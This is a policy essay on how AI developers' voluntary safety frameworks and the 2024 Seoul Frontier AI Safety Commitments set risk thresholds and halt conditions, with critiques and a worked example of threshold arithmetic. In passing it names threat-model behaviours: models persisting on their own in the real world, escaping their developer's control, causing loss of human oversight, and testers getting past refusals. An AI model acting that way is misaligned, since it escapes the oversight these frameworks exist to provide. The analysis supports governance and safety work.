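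*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind's announcement, added that the response should take account of the overall balance of benefits and risks. In a promise to halt, this lets a sufficiently useful model proceed at a level of risk that nobody fixed in advance, although it is a reasonable way to make most other decisions. The framework also doesn't name anyone who decides, and Google DeepMind aimed to have it working only by early 2025, though that was well before the company expected the risks to appear.

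The timing suggests that Google DeepMind wanted a framework to show at the Seoul summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* noted that the company would discuss it there the following week. Another forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, criticized the framework.

### How firmly each company promised to halt

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
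|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warning tests for the next safety level | A model's score in any of four categories | Warning tests for any of seven critical levels |
| Action if safeguards aren't ready | Pause training; no internal or external use | No release above "medium"; no further development above "high" | Hold deployment or development, or add other protocols |
| Who decides | Nobody named for test results; the board approves changes to the policy | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Nobody named |
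| Room for manoeuvre | New tests if the old ones were too cautious; looser rules in an extreme emergency | A pause is the "last resort" | The company weighs benefits against risks |

In the earlier example, a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and a signatory of the White House pledge could release it the next day. Under Anthropic's policy, the model would probably be at ASL-3. Training would stop unless the tighter security was already in place, and nobody could use the model until the experts had failed to break its safeguards. OpenAI would have to hold back the release until safeguards brought the score down to medium. If the model helped only people with basic knowledge of biology, its score would be high and development could continue. If it helped anyone at all, its score would be critical, and development would have to stop until mitigation brought the score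 down to high. Google DeepMind would write a response plan, which might or might not include a halt.

On paper, Anthropic made the firmest promise. OpenAI's limits were just as categorical but restricted development only at a much higher level of danger. Google DeepMind promised an outcome without committing to how it would reach it. Each company ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rules, and no outsider could order it to stop. All three have since revised their policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for instance, cut the four grades to two.

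### Support for a conditional pause

By the time OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies, people who worried about AI had already argued at length over whether such policies were a good idea. Some wanted development to stop at once, whereas under a responsible scaling policy it would pause only if tests found specific dangers.

ARC Evals thought the main attraction of conditional pauses was that people who disagree about the risk could both support them. Someone who fears a catastrophe soon and someone who thinks that fear is premature can both agree to stop if a model proves able to help build bioweapons. If the tests work, companies will pause when the danger is real and otherwise continue.

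Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case for the compromise in *We're Not Ready*. He had helped to promote the policies, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He estimated a 10% to 90% chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if companies built very advanced AI soon and in much the same way as they were building AI at the time. If everyone had shared his views, he would have chosen a global pause covering large training runs, research and hardware.

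But most people didn't share them, and Karnofsky feared that a campaign for an immediate pause would produce a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without a ban. Or a ban might cover large training runs while chips and training methods kept improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once it ended. He thought it more valuable to build wide agreement that some conditions would justify a pause. People who agreed to one set of conditions could still add others later.

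Paul Christiano, whom ARC Evals credited with much of the idea behind responsible scaling policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, because dangerous abilities would probably show up in tests before they caused a catastrophe. He put the probability that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. These are one informed person's guesses, and he had advised on Anthropic's policy. He also listed the policy's faults: the tests were extremely rough and had no clear relationship to risk, outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's security, and changes needed approval from the board but not from an independent body. Beth Barnes, a researcher at ARC Evals, agreed with almost all of his points.

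### The case against the policies

Campos, who had worked on AI standards alongside risk managers from other industries, thought the companies had skipped the first step of ordinary risk management, which is to set an acceptable level of risk. Their policies instead described abilities, which he called symptoms of risk, and used words such as "unlikely". Anthropic described an ASL-3 model as unlikely to be able to persist in the real world by itself. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. The ARC Evals limit for bioweapons had the same problem, because without an acceptable level of risk, nobody can tell whether it would be fine for a model to be able to help only 10% of people with life-sciences degrees.

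This objection seems right, and Christiano concedes much of it in his complaint about the tests. But adopting a standard would not have settled the matter either. Campos suggested starting from existing documents, including an international standard for managing AI risk and a profile based on the NIST framework. The general international standard on risk management, like the NIST framework, lets each organisation choose how much risk to take, and Campos himself called the international standards insufficient.

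He also objected that the policies had no systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of, though nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima had surprised the engineers. The policies also seemed to leave out the dangers of several abilities in combination. OpenAI's framework, two months later, included a process for finding "unknown unknowns" and acknowledged that its categories could interact, but its thresholds still had no probabilities.

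Campos objected just as strongly to the presentation. He thought the word "responsible" gave reassurance that the companies hadn't earned, and "scaling" presupposed the results of tests that no one had run yet. Anthropic had already specified the protections for ASL-3 models while it was still measuring how much biological risk such models would pose. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew, they put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several times above 1%, and as high as 5%, given how poorly anyone could measure abilities at the time. This casual poll of people he had picked is weak evidence for the figure. He proposed a better method, in which an independent body would choose a representative panel to estimate publicly how likely such a model was to be stolen and what would follow. He also wanted the policies renamed "voluntary safety commitments".

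Christiano partly agreed about the name. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible", and said the name might be wrong. He cared more about the content of the policies.

### The exception for reckless rivals

A pause by one careful company could let less careful ones overtake it. ARC Evals therefore suggested an exception. A company could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to keep working with governments on restrictions that bound everyone, including itself, and tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

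Campos called this a "white knight clause" and thought it destroyed the commitment. He argued that every leading company already believes it is one of the good ones, so any of them could use the clause. He also expected little from notifying the authorities, since a government so inattentive that it needed an AI company to rescue it would be unlikely to hold that company to account.

The duty to disclose is a real deterrent, because few chief executives would want to sign a statement that their company is creating an immediate danger of catastrophe. But ARC Evals does not include the public in its list of people to tell. Anthropic adopted a narrower exception, which Campos acknowledged was weaker. It could loosen its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state's reckless scaling made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help prevent it. It would consult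 governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's first framework had an exception for rivals.

### Whether the policies would displace regulation

The critics thought the worst outcome would be for governments to accept company policies in place of law. Campos expected companies to lobby for weak versions, and thought politicians would struggle to tell a weak policy from an ambitious one if neither quantified the risk. Wasil, another critic, reported that some people suspected the policies' promoters of diluting the debate on purpose. He was not convinced of that, but he thought it was reasonable to be suspicious of companies that asked to keep scaling.

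On 26 October, the day after Campos published his critique, ARC Evals responded by editing its proposal to state that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". In a footnote, it attributed the change to readers who feared that people would take the proposal to mean the opposite.

Christiano and Karnofsky also wanted regulation. They expected it to be stricter than anything companies would impose on themselves, and thought company policies would help bring it about. Christiano argued that the policies would give regulators working practices to study and make serious precautions seem legitimate. Karnofsky thought a government with strong public support for tough rules would treat the industry's policies as a minimum, and a government without that support would at least start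 from the principle of a conditional pause.

Much of the disagreement was about whether governments would have time to fix weak rules. A commenter on Campos's essay agreed that the policies were insufficient but expected governments to have many more chances to improve the rules as AI grew in economic importance. Campos thought dangerous models might arrive before governments could correct a bad first attempt. That first attempt was already under way, as the British government was encouraging companies to adopt such policies.

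## October 2023 to May 2024: how the UK government took up thresholds

In early September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK Technology Secretary, began formal preparations for Britain's AI safety summit, to be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One of the five objectives in the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representatives, started talks with the leading developers. Donelan also wrote to the companies that month and asked them to set out their safety policies.

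Donelan's request covered nine areas. Most would have been familiar to a company that had signed the White House pledge in July, but "responsible capability scaling" went beyond the pledge. Amazon's reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), reprints what she asked under that heading. She wanted to see any policy, even a draft, that a company used to decide how to develop and deploy increasingly capable models. The policy should include the conditions under which the company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or, where appropriate, developing a model.

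### What six companies replied

Six companies published their answers on 27 October, and Inflection joined them later. Only Anthropic promised to pause. Its policy was already five weeks old, and it had sent its reply in a letter dated 5 October, according to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic also wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, hoping for a "race to the top" in which companies would solve safety problems in order to keep scaling.

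OpenAI (2023) was still writing its framework. It promised "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophe but did not say whether stopping was one of them. It also described an existing threshold, above which a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with Microsoft had to approve either company's deployment of a model. The threshold was a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review. The board had no role in decisions about training. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021 and otherwise referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Neither company disclosed what level of capability triggered a review or what finding would lead the board to refuse approval.

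OpenAI's answer contains a good example of why a limit would help. Its testers had compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In some cases the model shortened the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself for someone to acquire such a weapon. That may well have been right, but saving several hours could be trivial or serious, and OpenAI had not published a threshold for how much help would be too much.

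Google DeepMind (2023) was "exploring" a scheme that would sort models into categories by potential risk and recommend mitigations for each category. Before training a model, staff would assign it to a category based on its predicted performance, with a margin for error. During training, they would check that its performance wasn't far above the prediction. A team that wanted to relax the mitigations would have to take its case to an expert committee. The scheme resembled a scaling policy in outline, but Google DeepMind did not define the categories or promise to stop.

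Google DeepMind also wrote that deciding how well a model has to do on a test to be safe enough is "a normative decision that needs to be taken in a legitimate way", a point the other companies avoided. It didn't suggest who should take that decision, and when it published its own framework seven months later, it chose the levels itself.

Amazon reported that its Titan models posed no added safety risk compared with access to the internet alone. It argued that researchers still needed shared ways to define and measure a capability, and it did not name a threshold or a pause. Asked when it would stop, Meta (2023) cited the White House pledge, which contained no condition for stopping. Meta thought the pledge struck "a reasonable balance" between present and future concerns.

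Fifteen researchers quickly scored the replies against 42 practices that the government had published the same day, giving up to two points for each practice. The table shows each company's total from *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) and what the company offered on scaling.

| Company | Threshold in its answer | Promise to pause | Score across all nine areas |
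|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety levels | Yes | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | Risk categories, still under study | No | 75% |
| Microsoft | A capability level that triggers joint review with OpenAI | No | 75% |
| OpenAI | The same joint review; its own framework unfinished | No | 74% |
| Amazon | None | No | 58% |
| Meta | None | No | 48% |

The total scores are a poor measure of limits on risk. Microsoft could get 75% while leaving the question on scaling largely to OpenAI, because scaling was only one of nine areas and Microsoft did very well on security.

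Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, gave every company an F. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he welcomed the idea of naming conditions for a pause but objected that companies were going to scale up unless some vague condition stopped them. He would have preferred them not to scale up unless they really needed to, and to specify in advance what would show that they did. He also asked what governments would do if tests triggered a pause at the leading companies while small research groups were not far behind, a case the British government's suggestions did not address.

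### The government's menu of safety practices

Those suggestions were in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Officials noted that six of its nine areas matched promises that many leading companies had made in the White House pledge in July. Responsible capability scaling was not one of the six, so the government knew it was adding to that pledge.

Under this heading, a company would start by setting "risk thresholds" in advance. The government tied these to dangerous capabilities as well as harmful outcomes, so they combined capability thresholds with risk thresholds. It suggested that companies consult outsiders, including government authorities, when setting the thresholds, because other people would bear much of the risk. Companies might also publish them.

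The company would then translate each threshold into observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether the model had reached it. The Hiroshima code, which the G7 published three days later, had no such step. The government's example of an objective was to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases" the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. That wording is no more precise than the code's until someone specifies the observations, and the government left that to the companies.

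It also accepted that nobody could yet write tests that would reliably catch every risk, so companies might have to consider expert forecasts, warnings from other developers and odd findings from open-ended testing. Relying heavily on such evidence gives a company a fuller picture of the risk, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check because observers are less likely to agree about a forecast than about a test score.

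To avoid exceeding its risk limit, the company could set a lower buffer threshold. In the invented example from the first section, the limit was a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. The company might set the buffer at 0.01 points, so that it has its safeguards ready before a model gets near the limit.

Each threshold would come with its own mitigations, and the company would commit in advance to proceed only if these were in place. It would then assess the remaining risk, because the planned mitigations might prove too weak. The government mentioned one possible standard for accepting this risk, "as low as reasonably practicable", which British nuclear operators already have to meet.

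The mitigations would depend on what the company wanted to do next, because the risks differ between further training, use by its own staff, public access, a connection to the internet and release of the weights. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so the government advised starting with small or reversible releases. A company might also need better security before even its own staff used a model, because someone could steal the weights.

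The company would notify the government when a model reached a threshold and describe the mitigations it proposed. It would notify the government again before deployment, after applying those mitigations and assessing the remaining risk. The government didn't propose requiring its approval for the release. It also admitted that the right authorities to receive such information might not exist yet.

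Finally, the company would prepare to pause training, or to restrict access to a model already in use, in case a model reached a threshold without the agreed mitigations in place. It might, for example, warn customers that they could lose access. A promise to prepare for a pause is weaker than a promise to pause, but here it has nearly the same effect, because a company that had committed to proceed only with certain mitigations would have to stop without them. The government also suggested outside verification, board approval of the policy, and named individuals accountable for key decisions.

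The paper was not binding. The government described it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said nobody should read it as policy that must be enacted. The government recommended no particular combination of practices, thought companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. A company could therefore adopt one practice, such as labelling AI-generated images, without adopting thresholds.

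Ministers described responsible capability scaling more boldly in the UK government's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Under their description, a company would specify the level of dangerous capability at which it would slow or pause its work. They also claimed that several companies were already doing this, although Anthropic was the only one of the six with a published policy of this kind.

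Outside researchers soon used the menu as a standard anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called its contents "best practices". In March 2024, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance. One of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define verifiable risk thresholds. So although Anthropic had made the firmest promise to pause, it still needed to define its thresholds clearly enough for several observers to agree on whether they had been crossed.

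### Bletchley and the road to Seoul

Donelan chaired the discussion of responsible capability scaling at Bletchley, and its agenda included "defining risk thresholds" and committing in advance to particular mitigations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records no agreed threshold, but participants thought company policies needed to develop further within "months, not years". They also saw those policies as "just the baseline" and thought governments still needed to set standards and regulate. In another session, on loss of control over AI, participants considered whether it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development.

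On the second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from the main developers to discuss testing. The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the companies that had answered Donelan's letter, along with Mistral AI and xAI.

Over the next six months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind finished their frameworks, and the British and South Korean governments prepared the Seoul summit. On 20 May 2024, the day before the governments announced the new commitments, Google DeepMind (2024) called for progress towards "a common, global approach" to frontier safety.

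Nobody who took part in the drafting seems to have published an account of it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) announces the result but does not identify who wrote the text. Time credits Clifford with leading the negotiations at Bletchley, but that doesn't establish who led them before Seoul. There is also no public record of which clauses the companies disputed. The finished text lets developers set their own thresholds, and it is unclear whether anyone ever proposed giving governments more power.

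The Seoul drafters evidently worked from the British government's definition of frontier AI or from something derived from it. The government's papers for Bletchley defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The Seoul definition is almost the same, with "or systems" added after "models". In both the British menu and the Seoul text, a company sets thresholds in advance, then decides on mitigations, and doesn't proceed if these are inadequate. This shared sequence is weaker evidence of copying, because Anthropic's policy had it before the menu came out.

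### Why threshold language arrived

Four explanations are plausible, and all four could be true. The documents support two of them well: some companies had already written policies with thresholds, and the British hosts wanted more companies to do so. It is much less clear that new government testing institutes contributed, or that companies signed because they hoped to avoid or shape regulation.

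**Some companies had already written such policies.** Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, more than a month before the British menu, and the government acknowledged that the menu included practices some companies already followed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary, counts Google DeepMind as the third company to adopt a safety framework, in May 2024. So three of the sixteen signatories had one by the time of the Seoul summit, and the new promise added fairly little to what they were already doing. OpenAI described the commitments on the day as "aligning with steps we have already taken".

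This explains where the drafters could find a model for the text, but not why the other thirteen companies signed. One conjecture is that they were reassured because Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar promises and were still releasing products. Another is that they didn't want to be absent from a list that included their rivals.

The government may also have influenced the companies. Clifford and Black were talking to developers in September, and Donelan sent her letter in the same month that Anthropic published its policy, so it is unclear from the dates who took the idea from whom. A year later, staff at Google DeepMind (2024) described their framework as broadly following "the approach of responsible capability scaling", the British government's term.

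**The British hosts and their advisers favoured thresholds.** Donelan asked companies when they would consider it unsafe to continue, her department published the menu, and she led the session on thresholds at Bletchley. Officials kept returning to thresholds despite the reservations they attached to the menu. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that governments at the Seoul summit also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own.

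It is harder to tell which individuals mattered. Clifford knew the heads of the leading AI companies well, and Time reports that he helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's AI safety research team. The government also consulted research institutes, companies and civil society groups while it wrote the menu. None of this shows who put thresholds into it. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from Acoba, the British committee that vets former ministers' jobs, calls Sunak the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. That is evidence that he was interested in the summit, but not that he was interested in thresholds. The letter concerns a job he took with Anthropic after leaving office, and his taking it does not show that the company influenced him in 2023.

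**New government institutes could test models.** A threshold is more credible if someone other than the developer can check whether a model has reached it. Ministers also made this connection. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, and according to the next day's press release, it was expected to continue the discussion of company policies. At Bletchley, participants in Donelan's session concluded that standard tests would have to come from trusted outsiders such as the new British and American institutes.

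But Donelan had asked her question about unsafe conditions weeks before Sunak's announcement. The Taskforce, which later became the institute, already existed, though, and Time reports that several developers had agreed in June to give it priority access to their models. Officials may therefore have expected to be able to test those models.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed to testing before release had not yet given the institute access. So less than a month before the Seoul summit, the institute could not have checked most of the leading companies' new models against a threshold before their release. The prospect of government testing probably made thresholds more attractive to officials, but no document shows that it caused them to be included,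 and Anthropic's policy had set thresholds without needing a government tester.

**Self-set limits suited companies that wanted to avoid or shape regulation.** A company that sets its own threshold can pick one it expects to find acceptable, and it may hope that a voluntary promise will make a law seem less urgent. This suspicion is reasonable, and Campos had raised a version of it before Bletchley, but what the companies wrote at the time gives it only mixed support. Microsoft told the British government that it favoured a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable models, which is an odd request from a company trying to escape regulation, though compatible with trying to shape it. Anthropic's wish for every frontier developer to adopt a scaling policy might reflect concern about safety, a desire for competitors to face the same burdens, or both.

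There is better evidence that voluntary limits suited the government. It had promoted a "pro-innovation" approach to AI since March 2023, and it described Donelan's request to the companies as an example of that approach's flexibility. At the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked her department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

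If any companies signed to avoid legislation, they took a risk. The government later began drafting an AI bill, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers intended it to make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding. Such a law could still have suited the companies, since it would have bound them to limits they had chosen themselves. Their internal papers are not public, so it is unclear whether any of them considered this possibility in May 2024.

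## May 2024: what the Seoul commitments require and what they leave to developers

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments consist of eight numbered clauses, a short introduction and a few definitions. In clauses I to IV, a company promises to assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it will keep risk below them, and decide in advance what it will do if it can't. Clauses V to VIII cover investment in safety, internal accountability, publication and the involvement of outsiders. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework showing how it was keeping the commitments by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

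In the introduction, the companies list shortened versions of the eight White House promises of July 2023 as "current best practices", so they adopt the substance of the earlier pledge and add thresholds.

### The sixteen signatories and four later additions

Nine of the sixteen companies are American, according to the list in Jackson (2024), *AI Seoul Summit*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House pledge. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, days before the French summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

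The agreements were largely settled before delegates reached Seoul, according to The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024). Its reporter thought the summit was useful mainly as a deadline and a public event, which gave everyone a reason to sign.

The commitments give a role to each company's home government, so the location of its headquarters matters. Britain helped to broker the pledge but is not the home government of any of the sixteen companies. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) OpenAI would consult the American government and Zhipu.ai would consult the Chinese government, and there is no procedure for reconciling the advice they get.

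### Clauses I and II: assessing risk and setting thresholds

Under clause I, a company assesses risk throughout a model's life, always before deployment but only "as appropriate" before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well mitigations reduce the risks of foreseeable use and misuse. It should also consider the results of internal and external tests, again "as appropriate".

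The early part of that assessment is particularly vague. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) discusses what it might involve, covering information such as where the computing clusters are, who owns them, how the company has secured them, and how many weeks the testers will have. The commitments don't mention any of these.

Under Clause II, the main innovation, each company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It then checks whether a model has breached them and monitors how close the model is to doing so. The clause doesn't specify who decides what is intolerable, but it is presumably the company, since the company sets the thresholds. The law firm Freshfields reads the clause that way, describing the risks as "deemed by it" (the company) to be intolerable.

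The commitments also don't define "severe". Governments gave the examples of biological weapons and loss of human oversight in a separate statement at the same summit. The companies seem to have had different risks in mind. In the UK government's press release announcing the pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Cohere's chief executive welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias. Those are real problems, but they aren't obviously ones that would make a company stop building a model.

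The Seoul commitments allow developers to base a threshold on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment, or other relevant factors. For biological weapons, one company might limit how much a model helps a novice, while another limits the increase in the yearly chance of an attack. A third might treat the threshold as breached if testers can get past the model's refusals, and a fourth if the model is connected to laboratory equipment. All four would be acceptable if it is "possible to assess" whether a model has breached the threshold.

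That proviso is the only test of a threshold's quality, but it does limit how vague a threshold can be. A company that borrowed the phrase "substantial risks" from the Hiroshima code would have to define "substantial". However, the proviso doesn't specify who must be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check would arguably satisfy it.

The company must also explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. If its limit is an increase of 0.02 percentage points in the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, it should explain why it didn't choose 0.01 or 0.1. An example might describe a model that guides a novice through making a known pathogen even with all its safeguards on. Neither the White House pledge nor the Hiroshima code included anything like this requirement.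 The explanation and examples give critics specific claims to dispute, even if the explanation is poor.

Finally, the thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which the company's home government is party, but the clause does not name any. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, bans states from making biological weapons but does not specify how much help an AI model may give.

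### Clauses III and IV: mitigation and the halt clause

Clause III is the least demanding of the four. Each company describes how it will identify and implement mitigations to keep risk within its thresholds. The clause mentions changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights, but it doesn't set a level of security or a standard for refusals. In clause V, the companies also say they will have ways to monitor whether mitigations are adequate and to find more if necessary.

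Under clause IV, companies set out the process they intend to follow if a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold. The process should allow further development and deployment only if the company judges that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. In the halt clause at the end, companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

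The phrase "in the extreme" could mean two things. It might describe abandoning a model as an extreme step, in which case the promise applies whenever mitigation fails. Or it might limit the promise to extreme situations, which would leave the company to decide whether a situation is extreme enough.

Even on the broader reading, the halt clause applies only if mitigations "cannot" do the job. A company with unfinished safeguards can say that they are six months away. The previous sentence of clause IV should still hold the model back until then, because the residual risk would be too high, but the company wouldn't have to abandon the model. A company can also nearly always try another mitigation, such as offering the model to fifty vetted customers or keeping it for its own staff. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already suggested that restricting a model to trusted customers could count as a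 mitigation. The halt clause would therefore matter most for dangers that don't depend on who the customers are, such as theft of the weights or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The halt clause logically adds little to the rest of clause IV, since a company that proceeds only when residual risk is below the threshold already won't proceed when nothing can bring it that low. But it does change the form of the promise. Companies "intend to follow" the process described earlier in the clause, while in the last sentence they "commit" to the result, which would make a breach harder to excuse.

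To keep the promise not to develop a model that poses intolerable risk, a company has to assess the risk before or during training, but clause I requires an assessment at that stage only where the company thinks it appropriate. A company could therefore skip the early assessment and discover only before launch that it should not have built the model. By then, the weights might have been exposed to theft for months.

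The commitments also don't define "deploy". OpenAI's framework used the word to mean release outside the company, while Anthropic's rules covered internal use too. A company that followed OpenAI's usage could give an intolerably risky model to its own researchers without breaking the promise on deployment, though the promise on development might still rule this out.

Capability thresholds fit clause IV awkwardly because capability and residual risk are different quantities. Suppose the threshold is that a model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. After refusal training, the model may still have that ability, even if ordinary users can't reach it. Whether its residual risk is now "below" the threshold depends on which version the company tests. It could test the model with its safeguards and find that novices get no help, or test it without them and find that nothing has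 changed. A risk threshold avoids the problem because it is in the same unit as residual risk. Koessler and colleagues' approach would avoid it too, since it uses a capability threshold to trigger safeguards and a separate risk limit to determine how good they have to be.

### Applying clauses II to IV to the invented example

The table applies the commitments to the hypothetical model from the first section. Releasing that model without mitigations would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.10% to 0.15%.

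| Step | Result in the example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure (clause II) | Increase in the yearly chance of an attack | The developer |
| Choose the baseline | A world without the model: 0.10% | The developer; the commitments contain no rule on baselines |
| Set the threshold (clause II) | 0.02 points | The developer, with "input from trusted actors" |
| Estimate the risk without mitigations (clause I) | 0.05 points | The developer, using outside tests "as appropriate" |
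| Choose mitigations and estimate their effect (clauses I and III) | 80% of the increase removed | The developer |
| Compare the residual risk with the threshold (clause IV) | 0.01 points, so the model passes | The developer |

The developer sets the risk threshold, assesses the model's risk, and decides whether the model exceeds the threshold. Outsiders may advise on the threshold and contribute test results, but the developer doesn't need their agreement at any step.

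If the mitigations remove only half of the increase, 0.025 points remain and the developer may not proceed yet. It can strengthen the safeguards past the 60% break-even point or restrict access. If restricting access removes a quarter of the remaining risk, just under 0.019 points remain and the model passes.

The developer could also pass without changing the model. It could review its evidence and conclude that the safeguards remove 61% of the increase after all, which would leave 0.0195 points. It could raise the threshold to 0.03 and publish its reasons, or switch to a baseline that includes a rival's model, which in the first section was enough for the new model to pass with no safeguards. Unlike better safeguards or fewer users, these changes would not make an attack less likely.

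Such a revision may still be honest, because the first figure may have been wrong. But the commitments don't bar a company from revising its figures after a model is finished but before it is released. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors to be wary of refined calculations in this situation. Unlike a nuclear operator, which has to convince an inspector, an AI developer needs only its own approval to revise its figures.

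Real estimates would also come with a range. If the developer thinks its safeguards remove between 40% and 90% of the increase, with 65% as the best guess, the residual risk is between 0.03 and 0.005 points, with a best guess of 0.0175. The developer can launch if it relies on the best guess, but has to wait if it requires the pessimistic figure to pass. Either choice follows clause IV, which doesn't specify how sure a company must be. This problem arose in practice in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced that year either that new models had triggered early warnings or that they couldn't rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a capability threshold.

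The thresholds also apply to one model or system at a time. If all sixteen original signatories each released a model that added just under 0.02 percentage points, together they could raise the yearly chance of an attack by nearly 0.32 points, from 0.10% to about 0.42%. That probably overstates the danger, since many attackers would need only one model, and the other fifteen wouldn't make them more dangerous. But unlike the aviation limit, the companies' thresholds don't come from dividing up an agreed total.

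### What the developers still decide

Besides deciding which risks are severe, each developer keeps control of six matters:

- **The threshold.** It chooses the kind of threshold and the level, and no minimum or maximum applies.
- **The outsiders.** It chooses which "trusted actors" to consult, and consults its home government "as appropriate". It has no duty to follow their advice.
- **Adequate mitigation.** It decides how strong the safeguards need to be. Anthropic's 2023 policy required experts to spend many dozens of hours failing to break them, but the commitments have no equivalent.
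- **Residual risk.** It may proceed "only if they assess" that the risk is low enough, where "they" are the companies.
- **Secrecy.** It may withhold information if publication would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- **Changes of approach.** It may change how it meets the commitments as the science develops, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

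The secrecy exception covers only the information whose disclosure would do the damage, although Computer Weekly wrote that companies would not have to provide "any information" where it applied. A recipe that testers extracted from a model clearly qualifies, but a threshold of 0.02 points hardly does, because knowing it wouldn't help an attacker. The company should also share what it can't publish with trusted actors, including its home government, though again only "as appropriate". The larger gap is in timing, because companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the commitments but face no deadline for an individual model. They also have no explicit duty to announce that a model has breached a threshold.

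Clause VIII also demands little. Each company agrees to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so, although this would be embarrassing, and the clause may have been intended to have that effect.

In 2024, the commitments probably had to let companies change their approach, because a threshold based on a poor test ought to change when a better test appears. Companies must publish their reasons, which makes it harder to weaken a threshold quietly, but they don't need anyone's consent. A company can relax a threshold because the old one was mistaken or because a competitor is ahead, and publishing the reason satisfies the commitments in either case.

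The commitments set no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and no outside body can declare a breach or stop a release. Under Clause VI, companies are to develop their own internal accountability arrangements and give them sufficient resources. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked the British government how it was helping to ensure that signatories honoured their promises. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied that the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with all the major developers. She mentioned no sanction in the answer as it appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

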